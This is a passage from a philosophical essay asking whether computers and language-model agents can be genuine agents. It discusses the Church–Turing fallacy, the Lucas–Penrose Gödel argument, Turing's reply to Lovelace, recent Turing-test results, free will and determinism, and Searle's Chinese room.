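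### "Turing proved that the brain can be computed"

The simplest argument that a Turing machine can do whatever the brain does uses "mechanical" in two senses. It assumes that a Turing machine can carry out any mechanical process and that the brain is a mechanism. In the Church–Turing thesis, a mechanical process is one that a clerk could carry out by rote. The brain is a mechanism in the sense that it works by physical causes. The stomach also works by physical causes, but digestion is not a procedure that a clerk could carry out by rote.

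Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, made a subtler mistake, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "equivalence fallacy". He argued that no machine could compute more than a certain class of functions, because every attempt to define a machine in general had led to that same class. But the attempts he had in mind were all analyses of what a person can calculate by rote. Their agreement is good evidence about the limits of rote calculation, but it does not show that machines have the same limits.

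John Searle drew a similar conclusion about the brain, though he denies that running a program is enough for thinking. He argued that a computer can simulate anything that can be described precisely enough as a series of steps and therefore, trivially, the brain. This follows only if the brain can be described that way at the level of detail that matters, and the thesis gives no reason to think it can.

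Copeland calls the general mistake the Church–Turing fallacy, and it is easy to make. In *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, a philosopher who had written an encyclopaedia entry on AI describes being astonished to read in the printed version that if Turing's thesis is correct, computers "can reproduce mental processes". Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing thesis, and the Church–Turing fallacy*, examined the best-known arguments from the thesis to the view that the mind is computational and found them all unsound. He still takes that view seriously, but as an empirical hypothesis that needs evidence from the study of minds and brains.

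Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands think the confusion has shaped cognitive science. In their view, researchers have long treated the Church–Turing thesis as a limit on cognition, and so have looked mainly for abilities that computable functions can describe. This may have been a sensible way to do research, but its success so far would not prove that computable functions can describe every ability.

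### Does the halting problem rule out human-level AI?

Other people argue in the opposite direction, from the limits of Turing machines to the impossibility of human-level AI. They typically point out that an intelligent person can keep asking "Why?" after any answer, but can also decide that an answer is good enough. To give a machine the same intelligence, a programmer would need a rule that determines, for every possible answer, whether the machine should accept it or keep asking. They say such a rule would have to solve the halting problem, so nobody can write it.

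Deciding when to stop a process is much easier than predicting whether it would ever stop. A parent whose child keeps asking why can stop after five answers without working out whether the questions would go on forever. A programmer can write a similar rule, such as stopping after a fixed number of questions or when further answers no longer affect what the machine will do. The rule will sometimes end an inquiry too early, as people also do.

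The argument also depends on people being able to do what machines cannot, and no one has shown that people can decide for every program whether it halts. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured, in modern terms, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can check the even numbers in turn and stop if it finds an exception. That program halts if and only if Goldbach was wrong, and mathematicians still don't know whether he was. If people could solve the halting problem in general, mathematicians could have settled the conjecture by reading the program.

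Particular cases of an undecidable problem can still be easy. The halting proof shows that no method can be right about every program, but a method can still be right about most of the programs anyone cares about and output "unknown" for the rest. Programmers already use tools of this kind. The proof also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer that runs without outside input or randomness has a finite number of possible states, so it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. In principle, one could therefore always find out whether it will stop, though for most computers this would take absurdly long.

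### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 is the basis for a more serious argument, because it starts with something that people do seem able to do. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules exact enough for a machine to check every proof. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic fails to prove some true sentence of arithmetic. For a system F, he constructed a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G, F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true.

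The halting proof leads to a similar result. Suppose that F proved only truths and could prove, for every program that runs forever, that it does so. We could then solve the halting problem by running any given program while generating F's proofs one after another. Eventually, either the program would stop or a proof that it never stops would appear. Since the halting problem has no such solution, if F proves only truths, some program must run forever without F being able to prove it.

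The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline it runs:

1. Suppose that a machine produces exactly those arithmetical truths that a human mathematician can establish.
2. Then there is a formal system, F, whose arithmetical theorems are exactly the statements that the machine produces.
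3. If F is consistent, F does not prove its Gödel sentence G, and G is true.
4. The mathematician can see that F is consistent, and therefore that G is true.
5. So the mathematician can establish a truth that the machine cannot produce.
6. This contradicts step 1, so no machine can match the mathematician.

If this argument is sound, it establishes the conclusion of the agency argument without any premise about agency, because a machine that could not match human mathematics would not be at human level in every respect. Penrose infers that the brain must use physical processes that no Turing machine can compute, so he also rejects the physical Church–Turing thesis.

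Turing had already answered an argument of this kind in a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society and again in his 1950 paper on machine intelligence. He accepted that a machine that never makes mistakes must leave some questions unanswered. But mathematicians make mistakes, and we still consider them intelligent. If a machine may also give wrong answers and correct them later, the theorems set no limit on how intelligent it can be. The statements such a machine produces need not be consistent, so step 3 of the numbered argument does not show that any particular truth is beyond it. Turing thought a machine should be allowed to learn from its errors, as a student is.

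Lucas replied that people's inconsistencies are slips, which they correct when they notice them. But a program can also revise its earlier output, so this doesn't distinguish people from machines. Penrose answers that the argument concerns what mathematicians can establish in principle, once they have removed their errors. This helps support step 3, but it makes the argument depend more on step 4, which requires the mathematician to know that the corrected system is consistent.

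Logicians have often been wrong about whether a system is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years on a system meant as a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902, while the second volume was at the printer's, Bertrand Russell wrote to him pointing out a contradiction in it. Church published a system of logic in 1932, and three years later his own students Stephen Kleene and J. B. Rosser proved it inconsistent. These systems had only a few axioms, written out in full by experts who had every reason to check them. A system equivalent to a mathematician's whole ability would presumably be enormously complicated, and the mathematician would not know what its axioms were.

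Hilary Putnam further objected that a person can usually prove only that G is true *if* F is consistent, which F can prove as well. To go beyond F, the person must also establish that F is consistent. But Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. A mathematician equivalent to F in ability therefore could not do what step 4 requires, so anyone who asserts step 4 already assumes that the mathematician is not equivalent to F. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems it can never solve. He believed the first, but did not claim to have proved it.

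### A claim about learning

A problem can be computable and still take far too long to solve. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human cognition may be a form of computation, but claim to have proved that creating human-level cognition is intractable, meaning roughly that the time it takes grows out of control as the problem gets larger. Guerzhoy (2024) explains their proof in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. A learner receives examples of situations and of what people do in them. It has to find a reasonably short program A that chooses suitable behaviour somewhat more often than chance, or Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε, where s is a situation, B_s is the set of behaviours that suit it, B is the set of all behaviours, and ε is the required margin. Van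 Rooij and her colleagues argue that any efficient way of doing this could also distinguish data that a short, efficient program predicts perfectly from data that no short program predicts appreciably better than chance, a problem already known to be intractable. Guerzhoy replies that this argument works only if the examples may follow almost any pattern, whereas human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players' moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess. The same reasoning would show that a program cannot learn to separate bright images from dark ones, which is easy. On his reading, the proof establishes only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. He argues that nobody has proved that human behaviour can't be learned efficiently, but he doesn't claim that it can.

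### Being computable and being an agent

If the physical Church–Turing thesis is true, a Turing machine with enough time and tape could simulate a bacterium or a human brain to any desired accuracy. It would not follow that brains are computers. A program can also model the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine, but most people would agree that the governor only follows the dynamics of its physical design and isn't calculating anything. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands use this example to distinguish a system that has a computational description from one that is itself a computation. A critic of AI can therefore accept that the brain is computable and still hold that no computation is an agent, but would then need to explain what a perfect simulation of an agent would be missing.

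If the physical thesis is false, brains might do something that no Turing machine can. That would be a serious problem for anyone who hoped to build human-level AI by simulating a brain, but it would not show that agency depends on the uncomputable part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary "accelerating" Turing machine that performs each step in half the time of the one before. It completes infinitely many steps in twice the time the first step takes, so it can determine whether any ordinary Turing machine halts. It still only follows its table of instructions, so if that is why an ordinary Turing machine is not an agent, the accelerating machine is not an agent either.

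The biologist Robert Rosen tried to connect the two questions by arguing that no Turing machine can fully model the organisation of a living thing. Neither Turing's theorems nor Gödel's establish this claim about organisms. The critics' standard example, a bacterium swimming towards sugar, also suggests that computing power is not what makes something an agent. A cheap computer could easily calculate when the bacterium should tumble and when it should keep swimming. The critics count the bacterium as an agent and the computer as a mere tool, so the difference they have in mind cannot be that the bacterium solves a harder problem.

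## Can a machine that follows rules act on its own?

The most familiar reason for denying that a computer could be an agent is that it does only what someone has told it to do. This objection doesn't depend on undecidable problems. Ada Lovelace wrote the classic version in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Critics now make a similar objection to language models. Keshet argues that drawing the next fragment of text at random is not choosing.

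Lovelace's words can support the claims that a computer always follows its instructions, that its programmers know beforehand what it will do, and that whatever it achieves is really their achievement. Turing accepted that every working computer follows its instructions, but he denied that the other two claims follow.

### Turing's answer to Lovelace

In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast in May 1951, Turing agreed that Lovelace had described how people were using computers at the time. A mathematician planned the whole calculation beforehand, and the less doubt there was about the outcome, the better. But he thought people could also use computers in other ways. He said that a machine that does anything except what we order has a mechanical fault, but that we can give an order without knowing what will result, just as a gardener can plant a seed without understanding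 germination. If a program did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, Turing was inclined to say that the machine had originated something.

In his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, Turing said that machines often surprised him, usually because he had done his own calculations carelessly. He also pointed out that the objection wrongly assumes that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. For example, a programmer can know every line of the program that tests Goldbach's conjecture without knowing whether it halts.

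Surprise is poor evidence of agency, though, since the weather also surprises forecasters. Turing's examples show that programmers cannot always predict what their programs will do, but they don't settle whether a program ever acts on its own.

In "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, Turing argued that giving the programmer all the credit for a machine's intelligence is like giving a teacher the credit for her pupil's discoveries. The teacher may be pleased that her methods worked, but she doesn't claim the results unless she taught them to the pupil. The comparison fits AlphaZero well, since its makers could not have found its best moves themselves.

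### Discipline, initiative and learning

In the same report, Turing divided intelligence into discipline and initiative. Discipline is carrying out orders exactly, and a universal machine is extremely disciplined. He defined initiative only as whatever else intelligence requires. He thought researchers should find out what initiative consists of in people and try to copy it in machines.

One of his proposals was a machine that starts with an incomplete set of instructions and learns from reward and punishment:

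1. When the machine reaches a situation for which it has no instruction, it picks one at random and records it provisionally.
2. If the teacher sends a "pain" signal, the machine erases all its provisional instructions.
3. If the teacher sends a "pleasure" signal, the machine makes them permanent.

Turing trained such a machine on paper until it could do the work of a universal machine, though he found the technique disappointing because it was so unlike teaching a child. Engineers now train language models in a related way, called reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, and the training procedure makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The engineers do not need to know how to solve the problem, as long as they have a way to recognise a solution.

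A learning machine's basic rules never change, but they allow it to adopt and discard more temporary ones. In 1950 Turing compared this to the Constitution of the United States, which stays much the same while Congress passes and repeals laws under it. As the machine's temporary rules change, its teacher may have little idea of what is going on inside it.

A machine can therefore acquire methods that nobody gave it, and Lovelace's objection is much weaker against such a machine than against Babbage's. But the teacher still controls the pleasure and pain signals, and so decides what counts as success. The objection that the machine's goals come from outside is stronger than the objection that it only follows orders.

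### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

The 1950 paper also answers the argument that people cannot be machines because a machine has a complete set of rules to follow and a person does not. According to this argument, no rulebook could cover every situation a driver might face, including a traffic light that shows red and green together.

Turing replied that "rule" has two meanings. A rule of conduct, such as stopping at a red light, is something a person can know and decide to follow. A law of behaviour describes what a person's body does, such as squeaking when pinched, whether or not the person knows the law. People may well lack a complete set of rules of conduct and still obey complete laws of behaviour, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that no such laws exist. Turing had written a small program for the computer at Manchester that answered any sixteen-digit number with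 another. The program had a complete set of rules, but he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one.

The same distinction applies to language models. A model does not consult the arithmetic that produces its text, any more than a driver consults the laws that govern her nerve cells. So following rules does not by itself distinguish the model's behaviour from the driver's. It would if no computable laws described what the driver does, but nobody knows whether such laws exist.

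### The imitation game

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a question about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In most later versions, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person of either sex. Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this forecast was separate from the criterion for passing.

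Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game with 126 psychology students and 158 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. Each interrogator held two text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a program, and had five minutes to decide which was the person. In some games, the language models GPT-4.5, from OpenAI, and LLaMa-3.1, from Meta, had little more than an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. In others, they also had to play a shy nineteen-year-old who likes internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, Jones and Bergen also tested GPT-4o, an older model, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows hand-written rules.

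The table shows how often interrogators mistook the program for the person, over 1,023 games. Guessing would give 50%.

| Program | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with character | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, with character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, without character | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without character | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
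| GPT-4o, without character | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When given a character to play, GPT-4.5 was judged to be human more often than the real people were. Even without a character, it met Turing's forecast, since interrogators were right only 64% of the time. By contrast, Temtsin (2025) reports in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that only one participant misidentified GPT-4 in a game without a time limit. Temtsin suggests that short time limits may explain earlier successes. But GPT-4 is also older than GPT-4.5, so comparing the two experiments does not show how much the time limit matters.

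Passing this test is weak evidence of agency. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the best clues that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems, and does not directly measure intelligence. It is even less closely connected with agency, since a bacterium, which the critics consider an agent, would fail, and GPT-4.5 passed while pursuing a goal that the experimenters had typed into its instructions. Jones and Bergen think it makes no real difference whether a successful performance comes from the model or its instructions, because further training could make the model behave that way without them. That is reasonable if the question is whether a program can stand in for a person in a short chat. The source of the goal matters much more if the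 question is whether the program acts on its own behalf.

### Does acting require an open future?

In the 1951 broadcast, Turing noted that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, but a program completely determines what a computer does. He saw two possibilities. Our feeling of free will may be an illusion, in which case the machine lacks nothing we have. Or we may really have free will, although nobody can tell this from our behaviour, in which case even a perfect imitation is "a mere sham". Turing did not know how anyone could decide between these possibilities, which no imitation game could distinguish.

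Turing's argument that a computer could imitate a brain assumed that the brain's behaviour can be predicted by calculation. He noted that the physicist Arthur Eddington had denied this, citing quantum mechanics, and he left the question open. He was inclined to believe that someone would find a program that behaved like a brain, but he admitted that nobody yet knew how to write one.

His two ways out omit compatibilism, the view that free will is real and compatible with determinism. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. Agency also doesn't require free will, as the example of the cat stalking a bird suggested, so a deterministic machine might be an agent even if it lacked free will.

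In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), the philosopher Helen Steward argues that determinism would rule out agency itself, in animals as well as in people. On her view, to act is to settle something that was still open. If the laws of nature and the state of the world a thousand years ago already fixed that a cat would pounce at noon, the cat had nothing left to settle. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell similarly argues in *Free Agents* (2023) that the physics of an organism's parts does not fully fix what happens next, and that organisms have evolved ways to use this openness to act for reasons of their own. If agency needs this sort of openness, no deterministic program is an agent.

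List thinks the openness does not have to exist in the physics or the program code. He says a system has free will if it acts on beliefs and goals, it sometimes has alternatives to choose from, and its beliefs and goals control what it does. Control here means that the action depends on the system's mental states. Suppose an AI agent edits the file that handles dates because it believes the fault is there. The agent has control if it would have left the file alone without that belief, and would still have edited the file with that belief in other similar circumstances.

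Having more than one possible action is the hard condition for a deterministic system to meet. List argues that a system can be deterministic at one level of description and not at another. Suppose the detailed state a₁ always leads to b, and a₂ always leads to c. A coarser description that treats a₁ and a₂ as the same state, A, allows A to lead to either b or c, even though the detailed states still follow deterministic rules. List thinks choices belong at the coarser level, where we describe people and some AI systems by their beliefs and goals. An agent's state of mind can leave several actions possible even if the state of its neurons or circuits allows only one.

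Steward could reply that the toy system is always in either a₁ or a₂, so only one thing can really happen next. A tossed coin also has two possible outcomes on a coarse description, and nobody thinks the coin chooses. List can agree that the coin doesn't choose, because it has no beliefs or goals. But openness that disappears under a closer description may still not be the kind that matters. The disagreement is about what "could have done otherwise" means. If it means that a different action could have followed from exactly the same physical state, determinism rules it out for people and machines alike, but determinism need not rule it out for either if it means that a different action was compatible with the agent's beliefs, goals and abilities.

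Daniel Dennett, whose work inspired List's, sometimes went further and held that free will does not require alternatives. Martin Luther allegedly said he could do nothing but stand by his criticism of the Church, and we still regard this as his own free choice. List answers that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values.

List would credit a system with free will only if describing it as an agent that makes choices explains its behaviour better than other descriptions do. He excludes thermostats and simple chess computers because it is just as easy to explain them as devices that turn inputs into outputs. AlphaZero may pass List's test, because saying that it gave up a bishop to open a line of attack tells us far more than listing the numbers in its neural network.

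The philosopher Frank Martela has applied the same three conditions to agents built from language models. In the abstract of his 2025 paper, he describes systems that set their own goals, break them into plans and adjust their tactics in response to feedback. He argues that such systems have "functional free will", which means that we need to assume they have free will to make sense of what they do. Keshet objects to this whole approach. He says that treating a system as if it had beliefs may help us predict it, but does not show that those beliefs mean anything to the system. List answers that a successful explanation is evidence that what it refers to is real, just as successful explanations involving gravity are evidence that gravity exists.

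*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts List's conditions as necessary but denies that they are sufficient. It reserves "strong free will" for beings that can revise their ultimate goals in light of their values, which it holds requires consciousness and certain moral emotions. Even if this is right, it gives little support to premise 2, because a cat presumably does not revise its ultimate goals either.

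### Does randomness help?

Adding randomness to a program would not make it an agent, so determinism is not the only obstacle. Turing suggested making a machine's behaviour depend on something like a roulette wheel or a supply of radium, but he added that this would not solve the main problem of how to program a machine to think. A thermostat that switched the heating on whenever a radium atom decayed would control the temperature less well, and it would be no more of an agent than an ordinary one. Steward and Mitchell can accept this, since they require that the agent, and not mere chance, settle what happens. A program that made random choices would also still be computation as Jaeger defines it.

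At each step a language model gives every possible next fragment i a score, zᵢ, and a standard formula turns the scores into the probabilities for its random draw:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

The temperature, T, controls how much chance affects the model's answer. Suppose the only candidates are "yes", with a score of 2, and "no", with a score of 1. The model answers "yes" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, it almost always answers "yes". At any temperature above zero, the same question can get different answers on different occasions. Keshet says a random draw involves no deliberation and does not make the model the author of the result, though it may look like choosing between alternatives.

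Keshet is right about the random draw, but a defender of machine agency can argue that if a model chooses anything, it does so in the computation that scores "yes" above "no". That computation is the same with or without a random draw. Keshet denies that it is choosing either, arguing that the model has learned only statistical patterns in language. He describes training as predicting the next fragment of human text, with no sampling until the model is in use. That fits the first stage of training but not reinforcement learning, in which the model samples its own attempts and the results change its later behaviour.

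Keshet also argues that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps and may compare several solutions, still do not recognise reasons *as* reasons. Yet when an AI agent abandons a change to a program because a test has failed, it is responding to a fact that counts against the change. Keshet would say that the failure means nothing to the agent. That objection is about meaning, and it could also apply to a machine that followed no rules.

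Randomness can help in a search. Turing gave the example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can try 51, 52 and so on, or try numbers at random, until reaching the answer, 81. Systematic search can waste a long time in a region without solutions, while random search may try the same number twice. Turing thought random search might suit learning machines better, because there are often many satisfactory solutions.

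An AI agent can use chance in the same way, by generating several possible repairs at random, testing them and keeping the best. This resembles Mitchell's account of an organism that uses noise without being controlled by it. Computers usually get their random numbers from a deterministic formula, but an engineer could replace the formula with a radioactive source. The agent would then have both an open future and a way of selecting among possibilities. If it still isn't a genuine agent, the reason must be that the user or programmer supplied the standard by which it selects.

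## Is a simulated agent an agent?

A programmer could in principle copy the user's standards too. Suppose a computer modelled a person's brain in enough detail to reproduce everything that goes into her choices, including what she cares about. On the philosopher John Searle's view, the computer would simulate her choosing, meaning that it would model her behaviour, but it would not instantiate a choice, because nobody in it would really be making one. If programs can only simulate agency, premise 2 is true.

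### The Chinese room

Searle published his best-known argument in 1980, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He imagines that he is alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside push slips of Chinese writing under the door. Searle knows no Chinese, but he looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes and pushes them back. The rulebook is a program for conversing in Chinese, and it is so good that the people outside think they are writing to a native speaker. The argument runs:

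1. If running a program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle runs the program by following the rulebook.
3. Searle does not understand Chinese.
4. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle's argument does not depend on what the rulebook contains. Bishop and Nasuto stress that he was writing about every possible program, which would include today's language models. Searle later argued more generally that programs have only syntax, or rules for handling symbols by their shape, while minds have semantics, meaning that their states are about something. Since syntax is not enough for semantics, he concluded, no program is enough for a mind.

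The most common answer, known as the systems reply, rejects the first premise. Searle does the job of a computer's processor, and nobody expects the processor alone to understand anything. If anything in the room understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper. Searle replied that if he memorised the rulebook, the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. But suppose someone asks him in Chinese where he grew up, and he writes a detailed answer about a childhood in Shanghai. Searle has no such memories and doesn't know what he has written. His failure to understand Chinese is therefore poor evidence about whether whatever is producing the answers understands it.

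The Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov had used a similar idea in a 1961 story. In it, a stadium full of people act as the switches and memory cells of a computer, and together they translate a sentence from Portuguese, which none of them knows. Dneprov drew the same conclusion as Searle. But no nerve cell in a Portuguese speaker's brain knows Portuguese either, so the fact that no part of a system understands a language doesn't settle whether the whole system does.

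Picturing a man at a desk also makes the work seem much smaller than it is. A language model with a hundred billion adjustable numbers performs roughly two hundred billion multiplications and additions for each fragment of text. A person doing one per second without sleep would need more than six thousand years to produce one fragment. Our intuitions about such a system are unreliable, even if speed is irrelevant to understanding, as Searle would insist.

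### Storms and calculators

In the same paper, Searle also argued that we have no more reason to expect a computer simulation of a mind to think than to expect a simulation of a rainstorm to leave us wet. Lerchner (2026) gives a biological example in *The Abstraction Fallacy*. A graphics chip may simulate photosynthesis perfectly, but it will not make any glucose.

Suppose someone simulates a pocket calculator, down to its logic gates. When the user types 2 + 2, the simulation displays 4. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) point out in *From cacophony to hierarchy* that this program performs the addition rather than only describing it, so a simulated calculator is a real calculator. Digital currency is likewise real currency, although a simulated tikka masala is not a real tikka masala.

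The difference depends on what a simulation copies. Let s be the complete physical state of a system, and let g(s) be its organisation, which is the pattern that remains when we ignore what the parts are made of. A perfect simulation shares the original's organisation but not its material. It is certain to share some property P as well only if

g(s) = g(s′) implies P(s) = P(s′)

for any two systems, so that systems with the same organisation never differ in P. Adding meets this condition and wetness does not. Chandaria and colleagues, who are writing about consciousness, conclude that Searle's storm proves nothing either way, because the example works only if consciousness is more like wetness than like adding. The same is true of agency.

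Some properties depend on how a system is connected to the world as well as on how it is organised. A simulated thermostat in a simulated room does not control the temperature of a real one. If an engineer connects the same program to a real thermometer and a real boiler, it is a thermostat, and many thermostats on sale work this way. A copy can also share some of a thing's properties and lack others. Lerchner uses the mechanical heart to show how much a functional copy leaves out, because it does not release hormones as a living heart does. But it really does pump blood, as he notes.

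### Does a computation need someone to read it?

If Lerchner is right, even a calculator adds only because somebody reads its voltages as numbers. On the standard definition, a machine that goes from physical state p to p′ computes the step from A to A′ if some mapping f gives f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′. Lerchner holds that this mapping exists only in the mind of a conscious being, whom he calls the mapmaker. The same series of voltages could be read as a melody, the melody played backwards, or a list of share prices, and nothing in the physics favours one reading. He concludes that consciousness must exist before any computation can, so computation cannot produce it.

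This would also strongly support premise 2, because whether a thing acts on its own behalf cannot depend on how someone else chooses to interpret it.

Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, reply that the causal organisation, unlike the labels, does not depend on an observer. A high voltage opens the same gate in a circuit whether an engineer calls it "1" or "0". They admit that a single series of voltages fits many descriptions, but the way a real mechanism would have responded to other inputs rules out most of them. A chess program's voltages might happen to match a recording of share prices. But if the opponent had attacked the queen, the program's voltages would have changed to produce a defence, while the recording would have stayed the same.

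Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, holds that computing machinery cannot understand anything, and in earlier work he argued against this appeal to what a system would have done. If we delete every instruction that one run of a program never reaches, the run goes exactly as before, so it is hard to believe that the deletions could extinguish an experience that accompanied it. This is a serious worry about experience, but a much weaker one about agency. A program cut down to a single run is in effect a recording. A recording of a chess game contains all the right moves but does not play chess, because being a player depends partly on what one would have done if the opponent had moved differently.

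### Organisation or causal powers

The philosopher David Chalmers has argued since the 1990s that minds are like calculators in this respect. He calls a property organisationally invariant if it survives every change that preserves the pattern of causal interaction among a system's parts. Most properties do not survive. If someone replaced a stomach with metal parts that interacted in the same pattern, they would digest nothing. Chalmers thinks mental properties are an exception, and for beliefs and desires his reasoning is roughly this:

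1. What makes a state a belief or a desire is its causal role. Perception gives rise to beliefs, for example, and beliefs combine with desires to produce action.
2. The pattern of causal interactions in a system determines which roles its states play.
3. A computer that runs the right program has the same pattern of interactions as a brain.
4. So such a computer has beliefs and desires.

The second step needs a qualification because some beliefs also depend on what the system is connected to. A belief about Vienna, for example, presumably requires some link with Vienna.

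Conscious experience needs a further argument, since describing what causes a pain and what the pain causes does not seem to capture how it feels. Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons with chips one at a time. Ma and Kanai report his conclusion that systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences. The fine-grained requirement excludes an enormous look-up table of stored replies, which could give the right answers but is organised completely differently. If a functional account of agency is correct, a defender of machine agency needs only the argument about beliefs and desires.

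Searle rejected the idea that organisation is enough to produce understanding. He considered a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, and imagined a man reproducing the same pattern by opening and closing valves in water pipes. Searle thought that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. In his view, brains produce understanding through their particular causal powers, much as stomachs digest food through theirs. He regarded the brain as a machine, so he accepted that machines can think, but he held that another machine could think only if it had causal powers equivalent to a brain's.

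Searle left it to neuroscience to discover what these powers are, which makes his claim hard to assess. If they are powers to control a body flexibly using information, a computer with sensors and motors might have them. If they are just the power to cause understanding, then saying that computers lack it repeats his conclusion. Searle could fairly answer that a cause may be real before anyone has identified it. Citrus fruit prevented scurvy long before anyone knew of vitamin C, and ships' doctors who thought the acid was responsible gave sailors vinegar, which didn't work. Copying a brain's organisation might similarly miss what causes understanding, though the scurvy example gives no reason to think it does.

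Living tissue does not seem to be enough for agency either. Bishop and Nasuto describe a robot that Nasuto and his colleagues built, in which a culture of rat neurons received signals from sensors and sent commands to the motors. They report no evidence of independent agency or understanding, and infer that these depend on the self-maintaining organisation of a whole organism. The experiment supports this only weakly, because it is unclear what evidence of agency a dish of neurons steering a small robot could have given.

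### Real effects and virtual worlds

A program with access to real tools has real effects, unlike a simulated storm, which doesn't make anyone wet. If an AI agent deletes a file, the file is gone, and if it makes a payment, the account contains less money. Such a system may still lack something that agency requires.

Bishop and Nasuto accept that a robot's behaviour is real, but they deny that the robot has agency, because nothing is at stake for it. They are right that having real effects is not enough. Water flowing downhill can roll stones, but nobody calls the water an agent. The question is then what makes something an agent and not merely a cause.

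A disk fault can destroy a file, and an AI agent can delete one because its notes describe it as an unneeded duplicate. The agent would have kept the file if the notes had described it as the only copy, whereas the disk fault doesn't depend on any description of the file. On many functional accounts, authorship of an action consists in this kind of dependence on a description, as part of a larger system of goals and plans.

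Lerchner would say that the meaning of the notes has no causal effect. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and it would switch in the same way if the symbols referred to nothing. But a nerve cell also fires when its voltage crosses a threshold, whatever the person is thinking about. If this explanation rules out a causal role for meaning in a computer, it should rule one out in a brain too. Lerchner answers that a living being's concepts are themselves physical states, made of its metabolism and grounded in its experience. The argument then depends entirely on whether meaning requires a metabolism or experience, and not on the thresholds.

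Adding a body does not change Searle's or Lerchner's verdict. The "robot reply" to the Chinese room holds that a program could understand if it had cameras and limbs. Searle answered that a camera would only give the man in the room more symbols to handle. Lerchner divides a robot's activity into three stages: sensors turn physical forces into numbers, a program manipulates the numbers, and motors turn the results back into forces. Because the program handles only numbers, he compares the robot to a weather model, which does not become weather when it is connected to live sensors. He is right about the weather model, but a program can control something without becoming it, as the program in a thermostat controls temperature while handling only numbers.

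In the opposite case, a program acts in a closed virtual world and has no effects outside it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues created in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent consists of a language model, a growing file of memories and a short description of its job, relationships and goals. The model rates the memories for importance, picks out the relevant ones, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen. One agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked them what they would like to do there and used their suggestions.

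The planning for the Smallville party may have been as real as a calculator's adding, even though nobody ate or drank anything there. A pilot in a flight simulator doesn't fly anywhere, but she really makes a decision when she sees an obstacle on the virtual runway and breaks off the landing. So an agent's surroundings can be simulated without the agent being simulated. Moving the Smallville program into a real town would change what it could achieve, and would probably change what its symbols refer to. But if the program was only a cause of its actions before, the move would not obviously make it their author.

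The answer is different on accounts that tie agency to living organisation. A program that simulates a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient copies the cell's rule for when to tumble, but it doesn't keep a cell alive. The simulated bacterium may have as much agency as the real one if agency consists in choosing between responses. But if agency consists in keeping oneself in existence, the simulated bacterium appears to lack it, just as a simulated storm gets nothing wet.

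### Original intentionality

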